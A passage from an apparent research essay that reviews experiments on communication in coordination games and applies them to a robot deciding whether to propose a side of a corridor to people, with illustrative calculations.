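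Suggestions worked far less well when they pointed to a worse option. Pairs of players then coordinated on the suggested option only 17% to 25% of the time, and 16% of the time when it favoured one player over the other. Individuals followed a suggestion to choose a worse option more often, 48% of the time in *How effective is advice from interested parties?* (Kuang, Weber and Dana, 2007). At that rate, two players deciding independently would both follow the suggestion about 23% of the time (0.48²).

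A suggestion may work without being perfectly public. In a stag hunt, where the better outcome is also the riskier one, *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* found that most players reached the better outcome only when someone suggested it. This held whether the suggestion was common knowledge or fell slightly short of it. That is encouraging for a robot in a noisy corridor, which can seldom be sure that the person heard its suggestion and knows that the robot knows this.

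### One speaker or two

Van Huyck and colleagues' suggestions came from outside the game, but a robot in a corridor is one of the players. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let the players say what they planned to do. The two players preferred different options, as the opposed partners in the corridor do, and nobody had to keep their word. In some games only one player sent a message, while in others both sent messages at the same time, either once or in three rounds.

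Crawford also describes Joseph Farrell's model of such talk, in which the players act on the first pair of messages that fit together and ignore all the others. If no pair fits, they play the mixed equilibrium.

The opposed partners' payoffs of 2 and 1 show how this works. Let V be what each party expects to earn if the current messages clash, and let q be the probability that the other party insists on their own favourite. Then

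expected payoff from insisting = qV + 2(1 − q)

expected payoff from giving way = q + (1 − q)V.

The two are equal when q = (2 − V)/(3 − 2V). With one round of messages, V is the ⅔ that each party earns in the mixed equilibrium, so q is 0.8. One party insists and the other gives way 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In the remaining 68%, the mixed equilibrium produces a match four times in nine, for a total of 62%. More rounds hardly help, because the prospect of another chance raises V and so makes both parties insist more often at first.

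Indifferent parties don't have this problem. If each names a side at random, their messages are compatible half the time, and every extra round halves the number of pairs that still disagree. The table compares these predictions with the rates Crawford gives for the experiments.

| Messages | Indifferent parties, predicted | Opposed partners, predicted | Players with opposed interests, observed |
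|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 44% | 41% |
| Both speak, one round | 75% | 62% | 55% |
| Both speak, up to three rounds | 94% | 67% | 63% |
| One speaks | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The experiments used different payoffs, so only the pattern is comparable. (The 41% comes from three papers by Cooper's group. *Communication in Games*, a recent survey by Agranov, gives 48% for the 1989 experiment.) When only one player spoke, the pair almost always coordinated, but nearly always on the speaker's favourite. This supports the objection that a robot that always speaks first would win its owner the better wall.

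A message from one player is not always enough to get people to coordinate. In the game of chicken, each player would like to press ahead while the other gives way, and both do badly if neither yields. Agranov reports that a message from one player raised coordination in this game only from 48% to 53%. The same problem could arise with vehicles at a crossing, where a driver may suspect that the other car will brake if they keep going.

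In a stag hunt, the players want the same outcome but worry about being let down. Crawford reports that they reached it 90% of the time when both sent messages, 53% when one did, and almost never when neither did. Agranov's survey includes later experiments in which one-way messages worked well and two-way messages gave less consistent results, so it is uncertain whether two-way messages work better. A reply can still help because a person who might otherwise stop and wait needs to know that the robot plans to pass, and the robot needs confirmation that the person heard.

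### Announcements by a computer

A neutral device avoids giving one party the advantage of speaking first. Duffy and colleagues tested such a device with 214 students in Hong Kong, who played 60 rounds of a coordination game. If two players matched, one earned 9 and the other 3, and the option they matched on determined who earned more. Before each round, a computer program announced one of two messages to both players, with equal probability. The instructions never called the announcement a recommendation or hinted that players should use it.

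| Announcement | Strangers, all rounds | Strangers, last 10 rounds | Fixed partners, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an option (X or Y) | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| Shows a symbol (@ or #) | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| None | 55% | 60% | 87% |

Strangers learned to follow a computer's announcement almost perfectly when it named an option, even though following it often meant accepting the smaller payment. Symbols barely helped them: four of the nine groups that saw symbols developed no shared meaning for them, and two of the other five settled on the opposite meaning from the remaining three.

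Fixed partners did well without any announcement. Seven of the nine pairs with no announcements took turns, so that each partner got their favourite about half the time, and two of these pairs did so without a single miss in 60 rounds. Turn-taking gives the same average payoff as following the computer, but neither partner risks a run of bad luck. A robot that meets the same neighbour every morning could likewise alternate walls. An announcement is more useful for a visitor it will meet only once.

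### Advice from someone with a stake

Kuang and colleagues studied what happens when an adviser, unlike the computer, has something to gain from the players' choice. In their first game, two students earned 6 points each if both chose *a*, 5 if both chose *b*, 4 if both chose *c*, and nothing otherwise. In the second game, a third student made no choice but earned 5 points if the other two both chose *b*, and nothing otherwise.

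| Who gains from *b* besides the players | Source of the advice to choose *b* | Players who chose *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No advice | 0% |
| Nobody | Experimenter | 50% |
| Third student | No advice | 61% |
| Third student | Third student | 63% |
| Third student | Neutral student | 81% |

Many players were willing to give up a point so that the third student would earn something, but that student's advice made almost no difference to what they chose. Both players chose *b* in 33% of pairs without advice, 31% with the third student's advice and 75% when the same advice came from a student with nothing at stake. Each condition had only 18 to 32 players, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

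In Cooper and colleagues' game, people follow a speaker who has a stake in the outcome, but in Kuang and colleagues' game they disregard an adviser who has one. This is probably because Cooper and colleagues' speaker also plays, so a listener who believes the message does best to match it. Kuang and colleagues' adviser was a third student who had no move to announce. A robot that says which side it will take is in the same position as Cooper and colleagues' speaker. A company that recommends a side to two people passing each other is closer to the adviser, and the two people may discount its advice if they know it profits from one side.

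The first game also shows how a bad suggestion can do harm. Without advice, everyone chose *a*, so every pair would have earned 6 points each. The advice gave players a second reasonable choice, and they split evenly between *a* and *b*. Randomly formed pairs would then match only half the time and earn an average of 2.75 points each (¼ × 6 + ¼ × 5). A robot that proposes keeping left in a building where everyone keeps right could cause the same problem, since some people will follow it and others will stick to the custom.

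### Honesty about how much each side minds

When interests differ, it may be more useful to know how much each party would mind giving way than to know what each intends. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people report this honestly. In York, 144 students each played 20 rounds, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. A player earned £1 for matching on their own favourite. Matching on the partner's favourite earned them either 65p or 90p, and only the player knew which. Any message was a report of this amount.

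The efficient choice is the speaker's favourite if the speaker reports 65p, because that speaker would lose more by giving way. A speaker who reports 90p would lose little and should give way. A selfish speaker would therefore always report 65p. But when only one player could speak, 79% of speakers with the higher amount reported it truthfully, and most of them then gave way. Listeners usually went along with the report, though they conceded less often when they had more to lose.

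Players matched 69% of the time when one of them made a report, 63% when both did and 52% when neither did. Two reports led to fewer matches than one mainly because the reports could be equal, and players can't use equal reports to decide who should give way. In games where both players told the truth, they matched 80% of the time if their amounts differed (100 of 125) and 52% if the amounts were equal (87 of 168).

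A robot may do best to ask the person how much they would mind and then fit in with the answer. The experiment is only limited evidence that people will answer honestly, because a lie gained at most 10p a round. In another experiment in Agranov's survey, players with private information tended to exaggerate it, but free conversation still raised coordination to 85%.

The wording of a proposal also matters. Wang and Houser (2019), in *Demanding or deferring?*, found that when people write messages freely, they convey both what they intend to do and how strongly they want the other person to follow. Readers responded to both, which improved coordination. A robot that politely says "I'll keep right unless you'd rather I kept left" leaves the person free to refuse, but it also signals that the robot has only a weak preference, and two polite parties could each wait for the other to decide. The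 robot can reduce this risk by starting to move right as it speaks.

Speakers can also make their messages more believable. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath of truthfulness before exchanging messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, speakers were more truthful and listeners trusted them more. A robot's oath would mean little, but a robot that always does what it announces could earn similar trust from people who meet it often.

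### Machines that lead and follow

Few experiments have tested an AI system that suggests one of several equally good conventions to people who are free to ignore it. The human-subject studies by Hu and Sadigh and by Guan and colleagues are among the closest, but both were small, and neither had the AI simply name a convention for people to accept or ignore. Duffy and colleagues' computer announced options at random, so players had no reason to wonder about its judgment or motives. It is unclear whether people would treat an AI system like that computer, like a neutral student, or like an adviser with a stake in the outcome.

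Research on robots has concentrated on proposals made through movement. Nikolaidis (2017) describes a robot whose actions help it estimate how a person will behave and also guide the person towards better ways of doing the task. The robot doesn't know in advance how adaptable its partner is, so it tries its preferred way and watches the response. If the person insists on another way, the robot switches to it, because persisting could lose the person's trust.

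A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose half of all people are adaptable and switch to the robot's side 80% of the time when it holds its course, while the rest switch 10% of the time. If a person doesn't switch, the probability that they are adaptable falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

They then have about a 23% chance of switching on the next attempt (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1), so the robot should give way. A robot that assumed everyone was adaptable would keep blocking the corridor.

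In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) found that people rated a robot of this kind as more trustworthy than one that followed the best strategy without considering how adaptable the person was. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048). The robot also had a reason to prefer one way of doing the task. A robot in the plain corridor has no such reason, so it has even less to gain from insisting on one convention.

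An AI system's speed of adaptation can settle who leads, even if neither side announces anything. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, had people move a cursor to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The size of the circle depended on the cursor's position and on a number that the AI was adjusting to lower its own cost. Each version of the game had 30 participants. At every step, the AI updated its action m by

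m ← m − α × (slope of the AI's cost with respect to m),

where α is its adaptation rate. At the highest rate, α = 1, it made its best reply to the person immediately.

When the AI adapted slowly, play ended near the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted quickly, play moved towards the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader and the AI as follower. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will make the best reply. People did better with the fast-adapting AI, while the AI did about equally well at either speed.

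A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose the person's cost is ½h² − m, where h is how far they move the cursor, and the AI chooses m and wants it to equal h. If m doesn't seem to respond to h, moving the cursor only adds to the person's cost, so they stay at 0, which is the Nash equilibrium and has a cost of 0. If the AI copies the person at once, moving to h gives a cost of ½h² − h, which is lowest at h = 1, where it is −½. A person who tries different positions will find this minimum without knowing anything about the AI's goal.

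In the corridor, a robot that instantly matches the person's side lets the person choose the side. When Isa and colleagues set the rate to zero, they fixed the AI at its own part of the Nash equilibrium, so it never held out for a better outcome. Their experiment therefore does not show that an AI can lead people by refusing to adapt. A robot that never adapts could plausibly lead people who do, since the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, but that needs its own test.

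### An illustrative rule for deciding whether to propose

These results can be combined with a robot's knowledge of local habits in a simple rule. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let

- m be the cost of a mismatch,
- c be the cost of making a proposal, including the person's time and attention,
- p be the probability that the person will keep left if the robot says nothing, and
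- e be the probability of a mismatch despite a proposal.

A silent robot takes the side that the person is more likely to take, so it faces an expected cost of m times the smaller of p and 1 − p. A robot that makes a proposal faces an expected cost of c + me. It should therefore propose when

c + me < m × min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose m is 10, c is 1 and e is 0.05, so the total loss from proposing is 1.5. If p is 0.7, the loss from silence is 3 and the robot should propose. If p is 0.95, the loss from silence is 0.5 and the robot should rely on what it has inferred. The two options are equally good when p is 0.15 or 0.85.

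The answer depends heavily on e, which differs widely between the experiments. The table keeps m at 10 and c at 1, and uses each experiment's failure rate as if it applied in the corridor.

| Source of the failure rate | e | Propose when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck and colleagues, equally good options | 0.02 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Cooper and colleagues, one speaker | 0.05 | 0.15 and 0.85 |
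| Duffy and colleagues, strangers | 0.09 | 0.19 and 0.81 |
| Cabrales and colleagues, one speaker | 0.31 | 0.41 and 0.59 |

With the last value, the robot in the example should stay silent even at p = 0.7. The messages in Cabrales and colleagues' study stated an amount of money instead of an intended move, so 0.31 is probably too pessimistic for a robot that names a side.

Treating e as a constant is also a simplification, because e depends on which side the robot names. Suppose a tenth of people ignore proposals and do what they would have done anyway. If 70% of people would keep left, proposing the left fails 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.3), while proposing the right fails 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7). The robot should therefore name the side it would have taken without speaking. Under this assumption, doing so never makes a mismatch more likely, and the only reason to stay silent is the inconvenience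 of speaking. In Kuang and colleagues' first game, half the players followed the advice and half did not, which suggests that proposing against a strong custom could fail much more often than in this example.

### Consent, unequal stakes and later preferences

The rule counts an encounter as a success whenever the two parties match, whether the person agreed with the proposal or merely gave in. Half of Kuang and colleagues' players followed the experimenter's advice to choose an option that was worse for both of them. A low value of e can therefore reflect deference as well as agreement. The rule also leaves open who sets c. The company that builds the robot chooses it, even though the people in the corridor have to listen to the announcements.

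A robot that minimises mismatches also ignores unequal stakes. The opposed partners earn 3 between them on either wall, so the robot has no reason to offer the person the wall that pays them more. In Agranov's survey, groups of three needed one volunteer for a costly task, and one member could send a message first. The senders mostly said they would not volunteer, someone else then did, and the senders kept all the gains. A designer could add a penalty for always favouring the same side, or have the robot take turns, as Duffy and colleagues' fixed partners did.

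Another remedy is to settle the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. Torges makes this argument about AI developers in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Developers who can't tell which arrangement will benefit them have less to fight over, so they can reach agreement much more easily through talk alone. Residents could similarly agree on a side of the corridor before they know which doors will be theirs.

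Finally, the rule treats p as fixed, although proposals can change what people do later. Kuang and colleagues' study provides a small amount of evidence on this. Of the 18 players who first received the experimenter's advice, nine chose *b*. When they played again with a new partner and no advice, only one did. The advice had almost no lasting effect, but players had a reason to return to *a* because it was the better option. People who have followed a robot to the right have no such reason to go back to the left, and repeated encounters could make keeping right the custom throughout the building.

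The robot could then mistake a habit its own suggestions created for a preference. Suppose indifferent residents were evenly split until the robot began proposing that they keep right, and 98% of them now do. Under the rule, the robot should stop proposing a side and infer it instead, which works well for passing people. But fitting a reward model that ignores what residents expect of one another would yield a preference for the right of about 3.9 points (ln 49).
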